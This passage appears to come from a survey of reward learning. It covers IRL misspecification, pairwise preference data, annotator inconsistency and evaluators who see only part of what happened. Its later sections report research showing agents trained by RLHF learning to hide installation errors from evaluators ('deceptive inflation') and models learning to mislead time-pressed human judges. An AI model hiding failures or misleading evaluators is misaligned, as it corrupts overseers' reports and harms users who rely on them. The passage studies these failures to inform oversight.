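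*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyzes how much misspecification (a mismatch between the assumed human model and how people really behave) the standard models tolerate. A system that assumes people always choose the best action tolerates none. The Boltzmann model tolerates some. If a person sometimes takes each possible action but takes the best ones most often, a system using this model will learn a reward function that gives the right best policy for the environment in which it observed her, even if her errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula. This guarantee doesn't cover the woman in the lift, because her most frequent choice is the wrong one.

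The system may also need to rank policies other than the best one, for instance if the best one is unavailable. In that case, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about the value of β, which changes only the scale of the rewards. Whether the system needs to find the best policy or rank the others, it must know exactly how the person discounts the future and how her actions affect the world. In 2023, Skalse and Abate supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct result, but left the question to later work.

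In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible if there is any error in the discount factor, however small.

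A loan shows how a small error can grow. Suppose a woman values a dollar next year at 94 cents today, but a system assumes 96 cents. She borrows $95,000 and agrees to repay $100,000 in a year, which is worth 95,000 − 94,000 = $1,000 to her. By the system's calculation, the loan costs her $1,000, so it has to explain her choice by assuming she gets at least $1,000 worth of pleasure from borrowing. If it assumes she gets $1,000 worth from every loan, it will accept $100 now on her behalf in exchange for repaying $1,000 next year, since 100 − 960 + 1,000 = 140. By her own standard, that loan loses $840. The discount factor was off by only 0.02, but the pleasure the system wrongly infers grows with the sums she moves between years.

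The same limit applies when a system is wrong about what a person's actions do, and therefore also when it is wrong about what she believes they do. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that can step in four directions on a grid. Suppose the agent believes the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to take it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One possible reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour. A system that believes the floor is not slippery will see the agent step right and conclude that the agent likes going straight right, even if the agent has the second reward function, which penalises that move.

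Errors in measuring behaviour can be worse still. Someone who slightly prefers tea might choose it 50.1% of the time, and someone who slightly prefers coffee might choose tea 49.9% of the time. A tiny error could make a system mistake one person for the other, although their preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that a system can't avoid this by considering only reward functions of a certain size, because large rewards that cancel out, like the shaped rewards in the corridor, can hide a weak preference. They show that for any continuous human model, including the Boltzmann model, no guarantee better than a distance of 1 is possible, however small the error in the observed policy.

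These are worst-case results, so a single awkward pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Such functions can be implausible, since few people would dislike moving directly right but love moving diagonally. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might recover some guarantees by excluding them in advance, as long as they don't exclude the true reward function. In the extreme case where only one kind of move earns any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best, so getting it wrong does no harm. But deciding which reward functions are plausible requires another normative assumption.

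### Models of how people go wrong

Researchers can also build known errors into the human model. Most systems assume that people discount the future at a constant rate. Psychologists have found that people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones. A person may therefore plan to skip dessert and then order it when the waiter comes. A system that allows for this can infer that she wants to eat less sugar, whereas a Boltzmann model would infer that she wants dessert. Skalse and Abate also describe work that allows for different attitudes to risk.

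Better human models seem to help. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) ran experiments with many models from behavioural psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, the experiments confirmed that a wrong human model can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and showed that these errors shrink as the model improves. The worst-case theorems don't guarantee this improvement, so it is some evidence that the worst cases are not typical. But the researchers could measure a model's error only because they knew the correct model, which nobody knows for real people.

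A system could learn people's biases from data instead of relying on researchers to list them by hand. In a 2019 paper, Shah and colleagues tried learning the human model and the reward function in two separate steps, and concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties. It also needs a starting point. Armstrong and Mindermann mention two that researchers have tried: assuming that the planner is close to Boltzmann-rational, or training it under supervision. Supervised training requires examples in which someone has already judged what the person wanted, which the system can't yet do.

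A rough model of human behaviour can be good enough for a narrow task. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. The quality of its recommended routes improved by 16% to 24%. Drivers surely make mistakes, but choosing a route is a familiar task that many people repeat, and the system had to recommend routes much like those in its data.

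### False beliefs and hidden reasons

Some apparent mistakes are sensible choices based on a false belief. Suppose a traveller will pay up to $50 extra to avoid a tight connection. She may think she has a 10% chance of missing it, at a cost of $500, or a 50% chance, at a cost of $100. Her choice reveals only the product of the chance and the cost. If the real chance is 2% and the system assumes she knows this, it will conclude that a missed connection would cost her $2,500.

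The system can separate the traveler's beliefs from her preferences by observing what she chooses after her beliefs change. If the airline tells her that the chance of missing her connection is 2%, and she will now pay only $10 to avoid that risk, then avoiding a missed connection is worth $500 to her ($10 / 0.02) and her earlier belief about the chance was wrong. This inference holds only if she believes the airline and nothing else has changed.

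Rawat and Rust survey how economists approach the problem in a field called structural econometrics. Economists use a record of a person's situations and choices to try to infer her rewards, her discount factor and her beliefs about what her actions will lead to. They assume that she maximises her expected reward given those beliefs, so they can attribute a bad outcome to a false belief but not to bad planning.

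Economists have another explanation for the apparent randomness in people's choices. They suppose that a person always takes the best option, but for reasons the observer can't fully see. If the value these hidden reasons add to each option follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, her choices match the Boltzmann formula exactly. The same choices may therefore come from someone who often makes mistakes or from someone who never does.

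Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 73% of days and cycles on the rest. With β = 1, this means that the bus is better by 1 on average, so we can value the bus at 1 and the bicycle at 0. If she cycles by mistake, her choices are worth 0.73 a day on average, and a system that always sent her by bus would raise this to 1. But she may cycle on days when the weather is good or she wants exercise. In that case, the average value of her choices is ln(e¹ + e⁰), or 1.31, and the same system would leave her worse off by 0.31 a day. The system can't tell from her record of bus and bicycle rides whether she needs its help. It would need to know what the weather was like, or ask her.

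### People who are still learning

People may also choose badly because they haven't yet found out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. A recommendation system that treats every early choice as a considered preference will misjudge their tastes. Most research on human error assumes that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, so it doesn't cover this case.

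Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove what an observer can learn under two assumptions about the learner. The first is that she has no regret in the long run, meaning the average amount she loses per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by guessing that her latest choice is the best one. But it may never learn anything else, such as whether she hates comedies or likes them as much as what she chose.

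The second assumption is that she chooses Boltzmann-rationally based on her current estimates, which gradually approach the truth. She then still chooses inferior options occasionally, so the observer can count her choices and find the rewards that would make a Boltzmann-rational person choose each option that often.

Suppose thrillers are really better for her than comedies by 2, and β is 1. She watches ten of each while she is learning, then chooses thrillers 88% of the time. After 100 films in total, she has seen about 80 thrillers and 20 comedies, and the observer estimates the difference as ln(80/20) = 1.39. After 1,000 films, the estimate is about 1.93. It gets closer to 2 because her early experiments make up a smaller share of the record as it grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove bounds on the observer's error that also cover tasks with many steps, where her choices affect which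 situations she meets next.

The observer still has to know β, and the bounds are weak for options she rarely chooses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that the Boltzmann formula doesn't describe how people explore. It describes someone who can't reliably act on her own estimates, and they assume that those estimates improve. If she gives up on comedies after two bad ones, her estimate may never improve, and the observer will mistake her early disappointment for a lasting preference.

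## How much does a comparison between two outputs reveal?

Someone who stops watching comedies after two bad ones provides no further evidence about her taste in them. A developer who wants that evidence can show her a comedy and a thriller and ask which she prefers, and can also ask about things she would never have tried on her own. But each answer shows only which option she chose. What a system can learn from many such answers depends on how people choose.

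### When comparisons are enough

Suppose a traveller compares complete trips, sees everything that matters about them, and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If she picks trip A over trip B 88% of the time, the odds are about 7.4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) is 2, and by the Boltzmann formula A's return is higher than B's by that amount. If she picks B over C 73% of the time, B's return is higher than C's by 1. A's return must then be higher than C's by 3, even if she never compared them. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the return of every possible course of events up to an added constant. If β is unknown, the unit of return is also undetermined. Neither the constant nor the unit affects which policy is best.

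Comparisons of fragments can reveal even more. In the corridor with places A, B and C, the true rewards and the shaped rewards give every complete journey from A the same return, so comparing complete journeys can't distinguish them. But a person comparing the single move from A to B with nothing happening would choose each half the time under the true rewards. Under the shaped rewards, where the move is worth 4.5, she would choose it 99% of the time. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons among all possible fragments determine the reward of every step that can occur.

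These results depend on people making errors. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the win is worth 11 and −0.5 if the win is worth 9, so it is the better choice only in the first case. In both cases, a person who never makes an error prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so her comparisons of outcomes never show whether to gamble. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 0.1 would pick the win over the safe outcome 75% of the time if the win were worth 11 and 71% if it were worth 9, so a system could tell the two cases apart with enough comparisons.

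Too little noise is almost as unhelpful as none. At β = 1, she would wrongly pick the safe outcome about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win were worth 11 and once in 8,000 if it were worth 9. No developer would collect enough comparisons to notice the difference. Asking her to choose between the safe outcome and the gamble itself would be easier. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles reveal the sizes of differences in value even when people make no errors.

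The noise also has to take the assumed form. Suppose the traveller picks the worse trip 10% of the time, no matter how much better the other one is. A system that assumes Boltzmann noise will infer the same difference, 2.2, for every pair, whether the trips differ by $5 or $5,000.

### What people judge in a short clip

People who evaluate robots or game-playing programs often compare short clips. The usual assumption is that they add up the rewards within each clip, a sum called the partial return. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead, by the clip's regret. When the effects of actions are certain, this is

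regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the return that the best policy would earn from that point on.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point with every step and is five steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps closer, and in another, two steps further away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first. The two models can also favour opposite clips. Knox and colleagues compare a car that is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost anything within its clip, so the partial-return model favours the first, but most people would probably say the second did better.

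Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons reveal the best policies in the environment, whether or not people make errors. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the clips that people rank highest show what to do in each situation. Comparisons based on partial return can fail to reveal the best policies in three cases, one of which is a choice like the gamble when people make no errors.

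Comparisons can also miss a difference that matters when a task's length depends on what the agent does. Adding 2 to the delivery van's reward for every step changes it from −1 to +1, so the van should now drive around forever instead of delivering anything. But people's comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same, because both clips gain the same amount. This is consistent with what Skalse and colleagues prove, because they also let people compare clips of different lengths.

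In the remaining case, each clip is a single step, and comparisons don't reveal the discount factor, γ. They may show that one step is worth 1 and another is worth 2, but not whether to take the 1 now or wait three steps for the 2. Waiting is worth 1.46 if γ is 0.9 and 0.25 if γ is 0.5. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language models trained on comparisons treat each answer as a single step. The comparisons therefore don't show how much a pleasing answer now is worth relative to a better conversation later.

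To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, where reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The partial-return model had a prediction error of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for always predicting an even split. The geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave to people's actual choices was about 54% and 57%, respectively, so both left a lot unexplained. With large samples, both models led to nearly optimal driving, and with small samples the regret model did so more often.

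The experiment may have favoured the regret model, since participants had been taught the rewards and had practised the game. Someone who doesn't know the best move can't judge how far a clip falls short of it. On the other hand, Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial-return model, which drove worse than a random policy when trained without it.

### Close calls and hidden differences

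Both models assume that people examine every pair equally well. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) drops this assumption. Economists who study rational inattention suppose that attention is costly, so people examine some choices closely and others hardly at all. Based on this idea, Xing models the log-odds that a person prefers one output to another as

log-odds = η + β × (difference in value)

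The difference in value is what the person would see if she considered everything relevant. β measures how much attention goes into the choice, and it can vary from pair to pair. η is a default tendency to choose one option regardless of what the two are worth, for example because it comes first or looks more familiar.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an old psychology experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson showed people four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Because the pairs did not differ in value, this preference came entirely from η, which was about 1.4. A default can also outweigh a real difference. If η is 1 in favour of a longer answer that is worse by 1, and β is 0.5, 62% of people will choose the worse answer.

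When β is low, a large difference between two options can produce the same choices as a small one. Suppose an AI agent offers a traveller two flights that differ only in the colour of the seats. One is better by 0.1, she can see this easily, and β is 1. The agent also offers her two flights of which one is better by 5, because the other has a clause deep in its conditions that makes the ticket worthless if she misses the first leg. Hardly anyone reads that far, so β is 0.02. In both cases the log-odds are 0.1 and she picks the better flight 52.5% of the time. A standard reward model would treat both pairs as near ties, even though the second is hard only because the difference is hidden. Xing argues that subtle failures of AI systems, such as fluent answers that mislead, are mostly of this hidden kind.

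Differences in attention can show up in the data. If every output has a single score, and the log-odds of choosing A over B and B over C are both 1, then the log-odds of choosing A over C must be 2. The log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A therefore sum to zero. Xing shows that a reward function can reproduce the observed choices exactly if and only if every such cycle sums to zero. The cycles still sum to zero if β is the same for all pairs, because only the unit changes, but they usually don't if β varies between pairs.

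Developers normally fit a reward model anyway, and it can rank the outputs wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People notice the difference between B and C easily but have trouble seeing what makes A better than either. The table shows one version of this example, in which each pair is compared the same number of times.

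| Pair (better output first) | Difference in value | β | People who choose the better output | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. When all pairs are equally common, the fitted ranking follows total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 and B wins 40 + 88 = 128. B has more wins because its advantage over C is so easy to see. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to produce B.

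Neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger reward model would correct this. Xing proves that for any values one assigns to the outputs, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. Even without defaults, any values that agree with the majority on each pair will fit if β can vary freely. The cycle test also misses some distortions. If people favour a familiar format by the same amount whenever they see it, the cycles still sum to zero and the reward model learns to reward the format.

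Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Cycles that no single score per model could explain made up about 4.2% of the squared variation in the log-odds. In simulations with sampling noise alone, this share averaged 2.5% and reached the observed level only 0.8% of the time. The misfit is real but small, and it may have nothing to do with attention, because the votes combine many users and questions, and one model may win on code while another wins on poetry. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result, which chance would then produce 6% of the time.

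Low attention also makes each label less informative. Suppose one of two outputs is better by δ, and a developer who knows β wants to find out which. Xing proves that the developer needs at least on the order of 1/(β²δ²) labels. For δ = 1 and a 5% risk of error, the minimum is 4 labels at β = 1, about 325 at β = 0.1 and about 32,400 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1 the better output wins only 52.5% of the time. Cutting attention tenfold again makes its lead about a tenth as large, and detecting that lead takes about a hundred times as many labels because random variation in the share of wins shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels.

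This affects which comparisons developers should pay for. In the standard model, a pair that splits evaluators evenly is the most informative. But if they split because nobody noticed the difference, more votes on that pair add almost no information, and the developer would do better to give a few evaluators more time or help. That can't work when evaluators have no access to what matters.

### How often people agree with others and with themselves

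Published agreement rates give some idea of how noisy comparisons are. Wu asked 50 people to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, and they agreed with the existing labels 56% of the time. Anthropic had reported 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 pairs of answers, compared with 60% to 75% in earlier work.

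Other studies use Fleiss' κ, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025) found 0.41 to 0.45 for descriptions of sounds. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) found 0.52 among three people who compared 400 pairs of replies in conversations about dementia care. Agreement is higher when the criteria depend less on taste. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), κ was 0.71, and all three annotators chose the same label, out of four, for 70 of 100 items.

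Two people with the same preferences can still often disagree about which output is better, because each makes mistakes. If each picks the better answer 75% of the time, they will agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or about 63%, of pairs. But Pyatkin, in the 2025 workshop talk *The Limits of Preferences*, attributes much of the divergence between annotators to differing viewpoints rather than error. Researchers can separate noise from differences in values by asking the same person twice. When combining participants' choices, *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) uses repeated answers to give less weight to people who contradict themselves.

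In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they should have known what they wanted. One answer in each pair was written with access to their personal memories and the other without. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. That is the rate we would expect if people picked their usual favourite 80% of the time. The sample is small, but such a rate would set a low limit on how well any reward model could predict a single judgement.

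People contradict themselves on ratings too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, 20% of such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 36% of pairs differed by that much. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

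Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of these answers don't express a preference at all. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people answered almost at random when asked the same political question months apart. Of 44 cases in which someone gave different ratings to an identical exchange, they classified 25 as answers without any underlying opinion and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. The classification relies on their judgement of what people could have an opinion about. Carelessness is another explanation, although they report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

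Averaging removes such noise only if it doesn't push ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence of a systematic bias. Careless answers could have a similar effect, since random ratings average 50 and would lower the score of any request that attentive people rate above 50. The average is wrong in both cases, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping these annotators would give a better reward model.

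Noise of this kind can be hard to notice in a trained reward model. Wu randomly swapped a share of the labels in HH-RLHF before training reward models on it. In a small model, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers. In a larger model, halving the gap took 33%. The usual measure of a reward model is how often it picks the answer people preferred, and swapping 10% of the labels lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping labels did the most damage on the closest pairs, where people are also most likely to be inconsistent.

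### What response times, ratings and reasons add

Response times can reveal more than choices about how much two options differ in quality. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single answer carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The most sensitive participant responded six times as strongly to the same difference as the least sensitive.

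Annotation platforms could record response times at almost no cost, and Xing recommends this to tell close pairs from pairs with hidden differences. The experiment doesn't test that use, because its hard pairs were all close. A traveller who never opens the ticket conditions may decide quickly, and her speed would then look like confidence. Eye movements are similarly ambiguous. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, but people may look longer at something because they are already leaning towards it.

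Developers can also ask how strongly people prefer an answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had first called an answer "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases, while those who had called it "slightly better" did so in 17 of 29, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The paper therefore trained and tested its reward model only on the strong preferences. This gives cleaner data but discards the close pairs, which had the greatest influence on Wu's reward models. A strength rating also can't reveal a difference the rater didn't notice, since someone who missed the clause in the ticket conditions will sincerely report that the two flights are about the same.

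Explanations seem the most promising addition, because people can use them to say what mattered. A comment such as "too long" explains a thumbs-down that would otherwise be ambiguous. But people don't always know why they chose something. In the stocking experiment, nobody mentioned position, and people cited differences between identical products. In Wu's experiment, participants chose between two chatbot answers, then were sometimes shown the one they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked to justify it. They noticed only 9% of 200 such swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

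The page didn't show the two answers side by side, so participants may have trusted the page. Some also gave reasons that fitted their original choice. A system can still use such reasons as hypotheses to check. If a traveller says she chose a flight for its short layover, the system can show her two flights that differ only in layover length.

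## What happens when evaluators cannot see or check everything?

Showing a traveller two flights that differ only in layover length can reveal how she feels about layovers if the page lists them. If an AI agent books the whole trip for her, she may see only a price and a confirmation number. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who use ChatGPT already rate answers based on web pages that only the model has read. In both cases the evaluator sees only part of what happened, which is called partial observation. Unlike overlooking a visible difference, this problem can't be fixed by paying closer attention, because the missing information isn't on the screen.

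### Rewarding what looks good

Lang and colleagues keep the assumption that evaluators are Boltzmann-rational, but they add a step before the judgement. The evaluator sees an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which courses of events could have produced it. She then judges the observation by the return she expects on average:

judged return = sum over possible courses of events of (her belief in each × its return)

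Ordinary RLHF skips this step and treats her judgement of the log as a judgement of what happened. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons, the system learns the return as she judges it instead of the true return. Training then favours whatever policy looks best to her.

Suppose an agent installs a program for a user. A successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error message is worth 0, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −1, because the user will lose time discovering the failure. An evaluator who sees no error in the log thinks there is a 70% chance that the installation succeeded and a 30% chance that the agent hid a failure. She therefore values a log without errors at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−1) = 6.7.

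| What happened | What the evaluator sees | True return | Judged return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | No error | 10 | 6.7 |
| Failure with the error shown | An error | 0 | 0 |
| Failure with the error hidden | No error | −1 | 6.7 |

If half of all installations fail, an agent that shows its errors earns 5 on average, and one that hides them earns 4.5. But the evaluator sees the first as worth 3.35 and the second as worth 6.7, so RLHF will train the agent to hide errors. Making the evaluator more suspicious would hardly help, because she would have to put the chance of success below 1 in 11 before a hidden failure looked worse to her than a visible one.

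She would judge correctly if she knew exactly how each agent behaves. A log without errors from the honest agent always means success, so she would value that log at 10 and the honest agent at 5. The same log from the agent that hides errors means success only half the time, so she would value it at 4.5. Lang and colleagues prove that a perfect Bayesian reasoner who knows the policy makes no mistake on average, but they consider this case unrealistic. A developer who could describe the policy that precisely would have little need for her feedback.

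### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which the evaluator overrates its outcomes, counting any she doesn't overrate as zero. Its underestimation error is the average amount by which she underrates them, again counting the rest as zero. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, which here is the truly best policy.

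A policy shows deceptive inflation when its overestimation error and its judged return are both higher than the reference policy's. The agent that hides errors is an example, with an overestimation error of 3.85 (half of 7.7) compared with zero for the honest agent. The definition doesn't require intent. Lang and colleagues base it on an account of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

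Overjustification occurs when a policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return. The policy gives up too much return to inform the evaluator. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but instead spends the whole hour proving how much they did.

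Overjustification can also occur in the installation example. Suppose the developer removes the agent's ability to hide errors but doesn't tell the evaluator, so she still values a log without errors at 6.7. The agent can now print a long report that proves success, but reading it lowers the user's payoff by 2. A success with the report is worth 8, and the evaluator values it correctly. Printing the report therefore raises the agent's return as judged by the evaluator from 3.35 to 4, while lowering its true return from 5 to 4.

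Lang and colleagues prove that whenever RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to an optimal one, at least one of the two failures occurs. A policy's judged return equals its true return plus its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. If the suboptimal policy has a lower true return but a higher judged return, it must have a higher overestimation error (deceptive inflation), a lower underestimation error (overjustification), or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that comparisons are unlimited and that training finds the policy with the highest judged return. It doesn't establish how much value is lost. An evaluator's errors can also be harmless, since a policy may look better than it is and still be the best available.

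Lang and colleagues then trained simulated agents on the judgements of a simulated evaluator. In one task, the agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on a graphics card. Success adds 10 to the user's reward, failure reduces it by 5, and hiding the failure reduces it by another 1. If the log shows nothing after the driver, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. In the other task, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then try to add NumPy, a package for numerical work. Success adds 5 to the reward and failure reduces it by 1. A successful installation leaves no message unless the agent writes a long log, which reduces the reward by 1.

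| Second installation and its chance of success | Evaluator's belief when the log shows nothing more | Truly best policy | Policy learned by ordinary RLHF | Policy learned when the system knew her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Try, showing errors | Try, hiding errors | Try, hiding errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop | Try, showing errors | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | Try, with a short log | Stop | Try, with a short log |
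| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | Try, with a short log | Try, with a long log | Try, with a short log |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases. In the second, trying to install CUDA loses 3.5 on average, but the agent tries anyway because stopping would look like a hidden failure, which the evaluator values at −5.4. In the third, the agent doesn't attempt the work, because an evaluator who sees nothing assumes that it succeeded. When Lang and colleagues varied the evaluator's beliefs and the penalties, the agent's behaviour changed almost exactly where they had predicted. The experiments have few states and an evaluator who follows the model by construction, so they check the mathematics but can't show how often real training goes wrong in this way.

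### If the system knows what the evaluator believes

When the learning system had accurate information about the evaluator's beliefs and used it, it learned the best policy in three out of four cases, as the last column of the table shows.

In the NumPy task, the evaluator who is 90% confident of success values a log with no further message at 4.5. The system can use logs that have only one possible explanation to infer that stopping after Python adds 0. It can then solve 4.5 = 0.9 × x + 0.1 × 0, where x is the value of a successful installation, and get x = 5, even though she never saw a success she could be sure about.

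The CUDA task doesn't allow this, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched error messages off. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, adding 1,000 to the value of one case and subtracting 1,000 from the other changes none of her judgements. A system that learns the wrong set of values will conclude that people strongly prefer having error messages switched off. The second row of the table has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck.

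Lang and colleagues call the set of all such undetectable changes the ambiguity. A change belongs to this set if it averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every observation she might make, and if some assignment of rewards to single states could produce it. The feedback determines the return of every course of events, up to an added constant, exactly when only the zero change meets both conditions. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best even in a fixed environment. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which a system that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs may do even worse than one that ignores those beliefs.

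If there is no ambiguity, the system doesn't need to know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns, which is more forgiving than Skalse and Abate's results on discount factors. But how small the error must be depends on the task. If the system assumes 80% confidence when the evaluator has 90%, it will estimate the value of NumPy as 5.6 instead of 5. If it assumes 10% when she has 5%, it will estimate 2.5, because she values the log at only 0.25 and the system divides that by 0.1.

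Finding out what real evaluators believe is the hard part, because their beliefs differ and nobody has a belief about every line of a log that runs to thousands of lines. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people believe about the few features that matter to them, such as whether the installation worked. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea theoretically, without experiments, and proposes using a large pre-trained model to stand in for the evaluator's beliefs.

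In the simplest version, the reward model reads only what the evaluator saw during training. Suppose it learns that she gives 10 to logs that confirm success and 6.7 to logs that show no errors. Suppose it also represents these logs as indicating a 100% and a 70% chance of success. It can then infer that certain success is worth 11 points more than certain failure. When it later reads the full record of a hidden failure, it should represent the chance of success as zero and score it −1. If it had read full records during training, it would have learned to give hidden failures 6.7, because that is the score she gave when their logs showed no errors.

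This requires the model to extract no more information from the log than she does. If a line in the log lets the model detect the failure but means nothing to her, the model will treat her 6.7 as approval of the failure. In that case, the system also needs a separate estimate of what she would have believed.

Some important consequences occur only after the evaluator gives her rating. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observation from misprediction, in which people misjudge how an interaction will turn out for them. A traveller may know every detail of her ticket, including an overnight layover, and rate the agent highly, then find out at the airport how badly she copes with the wait. Her rating would be more informative after the trip, and the method in *RLHS* simulates that hindsight.

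### Evaluators who run out of time

Evaluators of language models often have all the evidence but no time to go through it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of training in that situation. They used two models, each with 7 billion parameters, which was small for the time. One was given questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to each question, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

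For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model in two separate runs, one with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and one with a reward model that imitated people's evaluations of such arguments. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they first watched how people check programs. Their evaluators wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This test-based reward agreed with people's judgements almost as well as the people agreed with one another.

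Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students of computing or electronic engineering judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program, and were paid more for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements before RLHF | Wrong judgements after RLHF |
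|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, but the models barely became more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 1.8 points in the first row. In the second row, the evaluators did worse than chance, so the arguments were steering them towards wrong answers.

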